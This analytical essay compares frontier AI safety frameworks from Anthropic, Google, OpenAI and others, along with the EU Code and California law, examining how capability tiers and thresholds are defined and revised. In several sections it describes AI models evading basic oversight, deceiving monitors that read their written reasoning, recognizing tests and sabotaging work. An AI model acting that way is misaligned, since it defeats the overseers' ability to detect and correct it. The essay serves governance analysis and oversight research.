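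Williams and Freund also report a justification based on incentives. Because the higher thresholds would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached them. This is the reverse of designation inflation. ASL-3 safeguards turned out to be affordable, so a precautionary ASL-3 rating was fairly easy to give, but a precautionary ASL-4 rating could have forced the company to pause. When one level has affordable requirements and the next has ruinous ones, models would tend to be rated at the lower level, whatever their real differences.

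### Honest constraints and broken promises

The most disputed change in version 3.0 was dropping the commitment to pause. Earlier versions opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now says that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

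Williams and Freund at first reacted "rather negatively" to the rewrite but came round to it. They see three things Anthropic could have done:

- It could have kept the commitment and actually paused, falling behind its competitors.
- It could have kept the commitment and used an escape clause, a footnote allowing weaker safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. That would have given it an incentive to claim that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot.
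- It could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something in return.

They prefer the last because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow. They also stress that Anthropic didn't lower any protection already in place, and that it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards where the cost is comparable.

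Williams and Freund also take the objections seriously. Without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible warning, while a report that admits high risk but defends the release will not cause the same alarm. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let the promise look more binding than it was. Other companies may follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments without publishing similar reports. And if the problem is collective action, then by Anthropic's own reasoning it should campaign harder for regulation than it does. Williams and Freund would also have liked more commitments that Anthropic could keep regardless of what others do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

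The honesty argument holds only if Anthropic would not have paused. Six months later, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and still released its most capable model soon afterwards. That shows a leading developer can stay competitive after a short pause, but not that it could do so after waiting years for security that no company can yet build.

Even if the premise is right, it only justifies changing what the thresholds require. Anthropic could have admitted that it might be unable to build ASL-4 security alone and still kept AI R&D-4 as a description of what a model can do. It would then have had less reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed the threshold, because doing so would have committed it to less. This could have made the levels more informative, but Anthropic removed one of them instead.

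### Moving thresholds after February 2026

Anthropic has since revised two of its four thresholds and renamed the sabotage threshold "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". Version 3.2 changed none of the four.

The threshold for automated research has changed twice. In version 3.0, a model reached it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopts the first meaning and no longer uses a fixed period for comparison. The threshold is now met if AI progress is twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI, and if continuing the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". Anthropic also added that the threshold is met if its models can replace all of its research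 scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

In version 3.4, Anthropic requires progress to be twice as fast as it would otherwise have been and twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace ever seen without much AI help. Further acceleration must also be likely rather than just possible. Suppose, for example, that AI once advanced ninefold a year without help from AI. A chip shortage would now have cut that to threefold, but AI systems doing research keep it at ninefold. Two years of threefold progress make ninefold, so AI has doubled the pace. That is enough under version 3.1 if the trend could lead to further acceleration. Under version 3.4, progress would have to reach 81-fold a year, which is two years' progress at the earlier ninefold pace.

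Anthropic is open about this change. It wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and it reasons that progress might stay steady if other obstacles keep offsetting the help from AI. That could well be true, but if the chip shortage ended, the hidden acceleration would appear all at once, and the threshold would have given no warning. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and its three wordings in five months support that.

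Anthropic also uses this threshold to define a "highly capable" model. Version 3.0 required outside review of a heavily redacted report only for such models. Anthropic's promises to delay development when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have stronger safeguards also apply only to them. Raising the threshold postpones both the review requirement and these promises.

Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to making them. With its help, a well-funded team with recent PhDs must be able to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The potential damage need only be comparable to COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far greater. The threshold therefore requires less harm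 but probably more help from the model, which must now replace an expert rather than just assist a team. The new wording is close to the 2025 definition of CBRN-4 and seems easier to test than "significantly help".

### What a written argument adds

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months in place of higher levels. They cover all its released models and any internal ones that could pose significant further risks. For each threat, Anthropic must present its evidence and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, discuss whether it has crossed the threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify going ahead. It must admit to significant risk even if its competitors' models are just as dangerous.

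In an October 2025 trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, bases its misalignment assessment on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that unknown, severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if models recognize tests more often than it believes.

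The August report also discloses mishaps, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through one by one. An ASL-3 rating could not have shown, for example, that agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, or that Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

An argument in numbered steps also lets a critic accept the conclusion and reject the reasons. METR did this in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This matters for the next model because limited capabilities are the one protection that disappears as models improve.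 METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Readers of the public report could not have reached all of these conclusions themselves, because Jurkovic and colleagues had the internal version. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

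METR had much more access for its next assessment but could tell the public less about it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR could still share its overall conclusions. When a long argument is published without its best evidence, readers outside the company have to rely on its conclusion and the reputation of whoever checked it, which is roughly what a level gives them more briefly.

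Risk Reports also end with a rating that resembles a level. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", while noting that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The zone of ambiguity thus also applies to the boundary between two degrees of risk. Because Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, one rating can cover several of them. Readers who want to know whether one Claude model is more dangerous than another have to go back to the system cards.

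External review can at least correct an argument while people are still using it. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same topic in the August report, again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. Its main disagreement is that METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. Because Anthropic had defined that threshold, METR could state the objection in half a sentence without revealing any confidential evidence.

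## Why did Google add a level below its critical ones?

Google added two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) on which it had built its Frontier Safety Framework, less than two months after Anthropic gave up on defining higher levels. Google said the TCLs were meant to help it "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". It gave this explanation in a short note added in April 2026 to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), its post about the framework's previous version.

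The note doesn't explain why the three earlier versions had no such level. A likely reason is that two changes Google made in 2025 together left a gap. It first attached the same demanding review to every misuse CCL, then reserved several CCLs for more severe harm. A dangerous model could then fall short of every level. Google has not given this reason, but it fits the wording of the four versions.

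### Four versions, seven levels each

Google DeepMind (2024) defined seven CCLs in version 1.0. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) expected to add "several CCLs at higher levels" or in other areas. Google has since added new areas, but it has never added a higher level in any of the original four areas. Every later version also has seven named levels, counting the two TCLs.

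| Risk area | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy 1 | Removed | None | None |
| Biology, later CBRN | Bio amateur enablement 1; Bio expert enablement 1 | Merged into CBRN uplift 1 | CBRN uplift 1, reworded | CBRN uplift 1, unchanged; CBRN TCL added |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy 1; Cyber enablement 1 | Cyber autonomy 1, reworded; Cyber uplift 1, renamed and reworded | Cyber uplift 1, reworded; Cyber autonomy removed | Cyber uplift 1, unchanged |
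| Manipulation | None | None | Harmful manipulation 1, added as exploratory | Unchanged |
| AI research | Machine Learning R&D 1 and 2 | Renamed uplift 1 and autonomy 1, reworded | Renamed acceleration 1 and automation 1, reworded | Unchanged |
| Misalignment | None | Instrumental Reasoning 1 and 2, added | Unchanged, but now "illustrative" | Level 1 becomes the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL; level 2 removed |

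The biology merger removed a distinction between helping non-experts and helping experts, which OpenAI and Microsoft still make. In version 1.0, a model reached one level by significantly enabling a non-expert to develop a known biological threat, and the other by enabling someone with a doctorate to develop a novel one. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind replaced both with one level, which a model reaches by giving a "low-resourced actor" significant help that substantially increases their ability to cause a mass casualty event. A lone virologist with little money might count as low-resourced, so the merged level probably covers some experts. But a reader who learns that a model has reached this level can't tell whether it helps non-experts, experts or both.

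Google also removed the autonomy level, which covered models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. OpenAI demoted a similar capability two months later. Google explained in a footnote that its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. But the replacement levels measure something else. A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 if it understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. It reaches Level 2 if that remains true even when Google monitors its written reasoning. A model that openly copied itself on a criminal's instructions might reach neither level.

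For AI research, version 1.0 gave the example of tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole. The second may be no easier to reach, even though the multiple is smaller. If better algorithms and more computing power each accounted for half of progress, tripling the algorithmic half would double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).

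### One procedure for every level

Version 1.0 had four grades of protection for released models, from ordinary safety training to preventing all access to the dangerous capability, which Google called an open research problem. Google had not yet decided which CCL needed which grade.

Google dropped the grades in version 2.0. Any model at a misuse CCL now needed a safety case, which is a written argument that can be assessed and that shows how safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. A governance body had to approve the safety case before general release. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) justifies the change on the grounds that "all critical capabilities warrant this thorough mitigation process".

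Requiring the full procedure at every level was stricter than approving some models at a lower level. It also gave Google a reason not to add levels for milder dangers, since each new level would require the full procedure.

Google's language about pausing deployment or development became weaker over the same period. In version 1.0, if a model reached the warning stage before its safeguards were ready, Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, its response "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention a hold. They allow further development only if security is adequate, and external release only if the remaining risk is approved.

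### Did "sharpening" raise the bar?

Flynn and colleagues write that Google "sharpened" its CCL definitions in version 3.0 to identify the threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". In version 2.0, Google had called its CCLs conservative and said it wasn't clear how far they would translate into real harm. In version 3.0, it removed that remark and added harm to the misuse definitions.

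| Level | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Substantially increases a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event | Helps low- to medium-resourced actors enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Probably rose |
| Cyber autonomy | Drastically cuts the cost of attacks on weakly defended organizations | No level | Rose |
| Cyber uplift | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, compared with 2024 AI tools | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Unclear |
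| AI research, acceleration | Can speed up AI progress substantially (e.g. 2x), or has done so | Has done so | Rose |
| AI research, automation | Can automate the whole research pipeline at a competitive cost | Can automate the work of "any team" of Google's capability researchers at a comparable cost | Unclear |

The CBRN definition changed from ability to expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by its size. The phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" could mean that the added harm must be severe, or only that the attack itself must be. Suppose that "severe" means 1,000 deaths, a figure invented for this example, and that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1% to 2%. The attackers' ability has doubled, which sounds like a substantial increase, but expected deaths have risen by only 100 a year. On the first reading,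 the model is well below the new level. On the second, it is above the level, and so is nearly any model that helps at all.

The first reading fits Google's aim of singling out the worst threats. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) provides some evidence for it, since Gemini 3 Pro falls short of a CBRN warning threshold that an older Gemini model had reached under the framework's previous version. Google attributes this to a framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". But version 3.0 also counts help to medium-resourced actors, which makes the level easier to reach.

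Google clearly raised the threshold for cyberattacks on weakly defended organizations, because it deleted the level that covered them. In version 2.0, it had warned that automation would make such attacks much cheaper and that a stolen model could enable them at scale. The remaining cyber level concerns only high-impact attacks, though a thousand cheap attacks on clinics and small firms might do more damage than one on a power station. Flynn and colleagues don't mention the deletion.

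For high-impact attacks, Google removed the tenfold figure and changed the comparison from 2024 AI tools to a world without generative AI. Help that the 2024 tools already gave now counts towards the level. Together, the two changes could have made the level easier or harder to reach.

The acceleration level became harder to reach because, as Zhu found, it no longer covers a model that could speed up research but hasn't yet done so. Google's partial defence is that it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience should show roughly what a model can achieve. This defence holds once Google's researchers have rebuilt their workflows around the model, but not in the months before.

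How high the automation level is depends on how "any" is read. If a model must be able to replace every team, the level is close to the old one, but if replacing a single team is enough, it is much lower.

So Google raised the threshold for at least two of these five levels and probably for a third. But version 3.0 also made the framework stricter in some ways. It added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, and extended safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models at the AI research levels.

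### The two tracked levels

Version 3.1 has one TCL for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. The CBRN level is new. The stealth level repeats Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 almost word for word, with "work out" changed to "discover". In its changelog, Google DeepMind mentions merging misalignment and AI research into one risk area, but not that it turned one former CCL into a TCL and removed the other.

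Version 3.1 moved the stealth level below the critical ones but attached requirements to it. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind had called the whole misalignment section "illustrative only" and set no rules for accepting the risk. Under version 3.1, once a model reaches the stealth TCL, Google must periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company, such as building security infrastructure. If it finds the internal risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

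The lower rank may also be right, because evading basic oversight takes much less stealth than causing severe harm. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind argues that a model would need "top human-level stealth" to cause such harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. But the same argument makes it hard to see why Google removed Level 2, because a model that can deceive a monitor reading its reasoning is much closer to that standard. Version 3.1 gives such a model no level of its own above the TCL unless it also speeds up or automates AI research.

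Google can accept a model at the stealth TCL without relying on safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. But a model at this level can, by definition, get around basic oversight, and some of the evidence for its good behaviour may come from that oversight, so Google would need evidence that the model could not easily fake.

The definition also depends partly on what Google knows. A model reaches the level when Google "cannot rule out" that it would undermine human control, so a better test could move an unchanged model back below the level. Because doubt is enough to reach the level, readers can't tell whether a designation is precautionary or confirmed.

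### How a TCL differs from an alert threshold

Google has always had a warning stage, called an alert threshold, slightly below each CCL. Crossing it means that a model may reach the CCL before Google's next full assessment. A TCL instead describes harm that a model could do now. A model that helps with small chemical attacks but is no closer to enabling large ones could stay at the CBRN TCL for years without crossing the alert threshold.

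Alert thresholds and TCLs also lead to different actions. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. If the model is far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the test was a poor predictor, but Google can do it without publishing a new version of the framework, whereas changing a TCL requires changing the published text.

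It is now harder to judge how much warning Google will have before a model reaches a capability level. In version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, so an alert threshold had to give warning over a known interval. Google now reassesses a model when its capabilities have changed materially, which adapts better to uneven progress but doesn't fix the interval between tests. It sets alert thresholds only for CCLs, so a model can reach a TCL without first crossing one, although Google tests how close its models are to TCLs.

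### Where significant harm becomes severe

The two CBRN levels in version 3.1 have nearly the same wording but different consequences.

| | CBRN TCL | CBRN CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Low- to medium-resourced actors |
| Where the help counts | "Reference scenarios" | "Reference scenarios" |
| What assessors look for | A "material risk" of attacks | "Additional expected harm" |
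| Size of the harm | "Significant but not severe" | "Severe" |
| Before external release | Safeguards, and approval of the remaining risk | The same, with a safety case |
| Recommended security | None specified | Security Level 2+ |
| Alert threshold | No | Yes |

Google doesn't define "significant" or "severe" by a number of deaths, a sum of money or an example. Suppose a model would enable a small group to release a toxic gas in a railway station and kill 200 people. One assessor could call that severe without misreading the framework, since it is plainly a mass casualty event, the phrase Google used in version 2.0. Another could just as correctly call it significant, since OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

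Infectious agents are harder still, because the same release could infect nobody or start an epidemic. The assessor has to decide which outcome to rate, and Google DeepMind describes its own estimates of harm as "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". Another problem is the difference between a risk of attacks and an amount of expected harm. Read literally, the definitions could exclude a small but real chance of a catastrophic attack from both levels, because the expected harm might be too low for the CCL and the attack too destructive for the TCL. Google would presumably treat a model that posed this risk as having reached at least the TCL.

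Google's assessors may still be able to apply the boundary consistently. If they sort the reference scenarios into significant and severe before testing a model, they only need to find out which scenarios the model helps with. Google says it uses its harm estimates to prioritize scenarios, and ranking scenarios is easier than estimating how many people each would kill. Google can also report doubt at the upper boundary by designating a model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL".

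People outside Google can't tell whether it has sorted the scenarios, or where it drew the line between the classes. It could publish a range of casualties for each class without revealing any scenario that might help an attacker. It could also have two teams rate the same models independently and report how often they agree.

Google has since used both levels. According to its table of contents, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the CBRN CCL in about five pages and against the TCL in about one. The two assessments probably share much of their evidence, since both levels concern the same people and scenarios. If so, the choice between the levels depends heavily on how much harm the assessors expect.

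### Earlier action, little outside checking

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update for the Frontier Risk newsletter, an author at the research centre GovAI approves of the TCLs because they make Google assess and reduce risks before they become severe, and recommends that other developers consider something similar. This benefit doesn't require a precise boundary between the two levels, because a model that could be rated at either level would get safeguards anyway. A mistake would mostly affect whether the model also needed a safety case and stronger security.

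The lower boundary of the TCL matters more for protection, because this rule requires no CBRN safeguards for a model below it. That boundary depends on the words "material" and "significant", which are no clearer than "severe". However, Google says that, where appropriate, it applies safeguards before models reach its levels.

The reviewer asks Google to explain the difference between significant and severe CBRN harm, and calls the stealth definition "notably vague". It isn't clear which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level, which the reviewer considers arguably the more important TCL to get right. Google had used published tests of stealth and situational awareness on Gemini 3 Pro that could serve this purpose, but version 3.1 doesn't state what result would put a model at the stealth level.

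The reviewer also praises the new Security Level 2+. It builds on the level Google previously recommended for misuse CCLs by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. Anthropic had narrowed its own protection against insiders a year earlier. However, Google's recommendation is not binding. Google can accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

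The reviewer's broadest criticism is that Google still relies on its own judgment. Google may involve outside experts "as needed", but it doesn't specify when, in what role or with what information. In the new governance section, it doesn't identify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The section is also less specific than the one in version 2.0, where Google DeepMind (2025) named three internal councils that might approve a response plan and assigned one to review how the framework was working.

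The TCLs add little outside scrutiny. Google aims to inform governments when a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it makes no similar statement about models at a TCL. The reviewer suggests that Google publish regular reports on overall risk, as Anthropic does. The reviewer also tentatively welcomes the fact that Google appears to have kept everything in one document, while Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate framework to meet their legal obligations.

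## Have legal duties brought lower levels back?

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer counts as large if its yearly revenue is above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers use these frameworks to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. The European Union has similar requirements for the most advanced models on its market, and in July 2025 it released a voluntary Code of Practice on how to meet them.

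On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to address both sets of rules. It has three numbered tiers each for cyber offense, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Tier 1 names the range below High, which had no name after OpenAI dropped Low and Medium in 2025. But the tier covers nearly that whole range, so readers learn little more from "Tier 1" than from "below High".

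### Two tiers copied, one added

OpenAI took its Tier 3 definitions for cyber offense and CBRN almost word for word from the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, and its Tier 2 definition for CBRN almost word for word from the High level. Tier 2 for cyber offense adds to High the condition that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". This condition probably excludes very little, since a model that automates whole attacks would help a small group at least as much as a large one.

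The table shows where the same biological capability falls in OpenAI's three documents.

| What the model can do | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) | Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than a search engine | Low | No name | Tier 1 |
| Help experts with a known weapon | Medium | No name | Tier 1 |
| Enable a novice to make a known weapon | High | High | Tier 2 |
| Enable an expert to make a highly dangerous new one | Critical | Critical | Tier 3 |

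If a developer merges Low and Medium and later calls the merged group Tier 1, its labels give readers no more information than before, because they still don't separate Low from Medium.

Tier 1 has a written description that outsiders can cite if they think it covers capabilities too dangerous for the lowest tier. In CBRN, OpenAI's examples of what a Tier 1 model might do include finding common faults in a procedure without being asked and giving step-by-step guidance "with specific parameters". In cyber offense, Tier 1 includes "material technical assistance" to attacks that use known methods, such as coordinated campaigns against several organizations. A model that makes a skilled hacker twice as fast had no level in version 2. It now falls in Tier 1, along with models no more useful than a public website.

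Tiers 2 and 3 in OpenAI's CBRN section mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI's stated reason is that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are mostly new. A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives people only in narrow tests that push it to. A Tier 2 model has about the same impact as an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by people who monitor its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

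Each of these tiers combines skill with stealth, and a model could have one without the other. A model that does expert work but is bad at hiding what it does would meet only half of Tier 2, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would rate such a model. Google's tracked level for stealth avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how well the model does its job.

OpenAI also lists harmful manipulation as a risk category, 13 months after it dropped persuasion. This fits a wider trend, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that several developers added sections on risks such as manipulation and misalignment to their frameworks in 2025. But OpenAI's section on manipulation has only a paragraph where the tiers should be. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before release, particularly against influence operations.

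### Fifty deaths or several thousand

The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is at least 40 times as many people, counting the gravely injured, and at least 200 times as much money. OpenAI says it set this threshold high in 2025 so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

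OpenAI set a much lower bar for harm in its Frontier Governance Framework but kept the same capability thresholds, though one would expect those to be lower too. For example, a model might be unable to automate an attack but give a criminal gang enough help with known methods to do $3 billion of damage to a country's hospitals. That is three times the framework's bar, but the model would still be in Tier 1, along with models that give no help.

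OpenAI might still add safeguards before releasing the model, because it promises not to deploy any covered model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, whatever its tier. But that decision would depend on OpenAI's overall judgment of the risk, and outsiders would get no warning from the tier.

### What the European Code requires of a tier

The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is more specific about tiers. A developer that signs the Code must define its tiers in terms of what models can do, though it may also consider their propensities or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier "that has not been reached by the model".

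Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must define tiers for all four, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. OpenAI's public document has no tiers for manipulation.

The developer must also describe in general terms the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be, for example, a range of dates or a probability distribution. The public could learn more about how close the next threshold is from such a forecast than from the old Medium level. OpenAI's public document includes neither the safeguards for each tier nor the forecasts.

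OpenAI may still comply, because the missing parts could be in the unredacted version that signatories must give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. OpenAI describes the public document as a summary of its framework for EU purposes. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticizes the Code for this lack of transparency, since it requires developers to publish even summaries only under limited conditions.

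CSET sees the tiers as valuable mainly because developers have to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. Developers still set that level themselves, but they can't adjust it just before a launch. OpenAI published its standard for a Critical model in the same announcement as its finding that Astra met that standard. A signatory following the Code would have described the safeguards for that tier, at least in outline, before any model reached it.

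It is harder to say what counts as measurable. Tier 3 for cyber offense requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and two testers could disagree about how many that is. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a cyber tier that a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR says its tiers are only examples and the Code doesn't prescribe them. A number like this can be a poor guide to danger, because solving an eight-hour challenge is not the same as breaking into a defended company. But an outsider who had the challenges could check whether a model reaches the tier.

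None of these rules requires a low tier. When OpenAI published the framework in May 2026, none of its models had reached Critical, so High and Critical alone would have left one tier unreached in both cyber offense and biology. The Code therefore doesn't explain Tier 1. California's law doesn't seem to explain it either, since Anthropic supported that law partly because it gives developers flexibility in how they implement their safety measures. OpenAI gives no reason for Tier 1. Perhaps it wanted every model it reports on to have a tier.

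It isn't surprising that OpenAI reused its old levels for the rest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares state bills with international and voluntary rules, found that only modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law.

### A model in the top tier

In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, which made the requirement for an unreached tier a practical problem. Tier 3 has the same wording as Critical, so Astra should be in Tier 3, and the May framework has no Tier 4. The three tiers therefore don't satisfy the Code for Astra, though they do for GPT-6 Luna, which is rated High and is still below Tier 3. METR reads the requirement more broadly, as calling for a tier beyond anything the developer's models can currently do. Under that reading, the cyber tiers no longer satisfy the Code for any of OpenAI's models.

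The Code allows the release of a top-tier model if the remaining risk is acceptable. But OpenAI needs a new tier, and it can't replace tiers with other criteria because cyber offence is one of the four specified risks. It could split Tier 3 or define a Tier 4, perhaps for models that can break into networks while skilled defenders are trying to stop them. It could also raise the Tier 3 threshold until Astra no longer meets it, which would comply with the rule's wording but make the tiers worse.

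The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) makes the last option harder to hide. Signatories must reassess their framework at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, for instance because a model's capabilities have changed materially. They must then update it without undue delay and record what they changed and why. OpenAI promises to publish its changes and reasons within 30 days of any material update, so outsiders should be able to see which option it chose.

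This is the only rule in either jurisdiction that directly addresses the crowding of models at the top of a scale. It guarantees a tier above the strongest model, but doesn't ensure that the tier is useful. A developer could define its highest tier so that no model ever reaches it, as OpenAI did in 2023 with a clause about attacks on "all software projects". The requirement that tiers be measurable should prevent this, if the AI Office enforces it.

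### Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic separated its legal and voluntary documents five months before OpenAI did. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses for that law "and other regulatory requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary policy. According to Anthropic's announcement, the compliance framework has a tiered system for evaluating models in cyber offense, CBRN, and sabotage and loss of control. The announcement doesn't list or describe the tiers, or give their number, so it doesn't show whether there is one for weaker models.

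In February 2026, Anthropic removed nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and cyber operations from its voluntary policy, but its legal compliance framework had covered all three when it came out. Anyone who read only the voluntary policy would conclude that Anthropic had no levels for hacking. The announcement's list of risks doesn't include harmful manipulation, although the EU Code requires tiers for it. Anthropic may deal with manipulation elsewhere, because its February post introducing the new policy describes the compliance framework as one of the public documents it uses to meet requirements in California, New York and the EU.

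Microsoft and Meta had lower levels without pressure from either law. Microsoft's framework separates low from medium risk, a distinction that OpenAI dropped and Tier 1 doesn't restore.

Meta uses a lower level, "moderate", to describe how much risk may remain in a deployed model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists version 1.1, from July 2025, as Meta's framework at the time. In the revision that Zhu examined, Meta allows the deployment of a High model if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. OpenAI's Medium level served the same purpose until 2025. Its Tier 1 doesn't, because OpenAI never says that safeguards must bring a Tier 2 model down to Tier 1. Meta's level doesn't come from the EU Code, which CSET says the company declined to sign.

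### One document or two

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they keep two documents so that their voluntary policy can go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and says that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. Unlike the framework, the legal document covers only models that meet the laws' definitions, which depend partly on how much computing power went into training.

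The companies probably have another reason for keeping two documents, though neither states it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) explains that California's law requires a developer to keep the commitments in its own framework. ARI is an advocacy group that wants stricter rules. If a company had only one document, every ambitious promise in it could become a legal liability, and lawyers would advise making fewer. A company with a separate voluntary document can experiment there.

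The same arrangement lets a company keep its most demanding promises out of the document that legally binds it. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's law, but only the Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards. For Tier 3, the legal document requires only that remaining risk be acceptable. It also omits the column of required safeguards that caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex three months earlier. Nothing shows that OpenAI separated the documents because of that dispute, but the experience would have given it good reason to prefer vaguer wording in the version that regulators enforce.

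The law might still apply to false claims in the voluntary policy. It bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Enforcement would be difficult either way because, as ARI points out, the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

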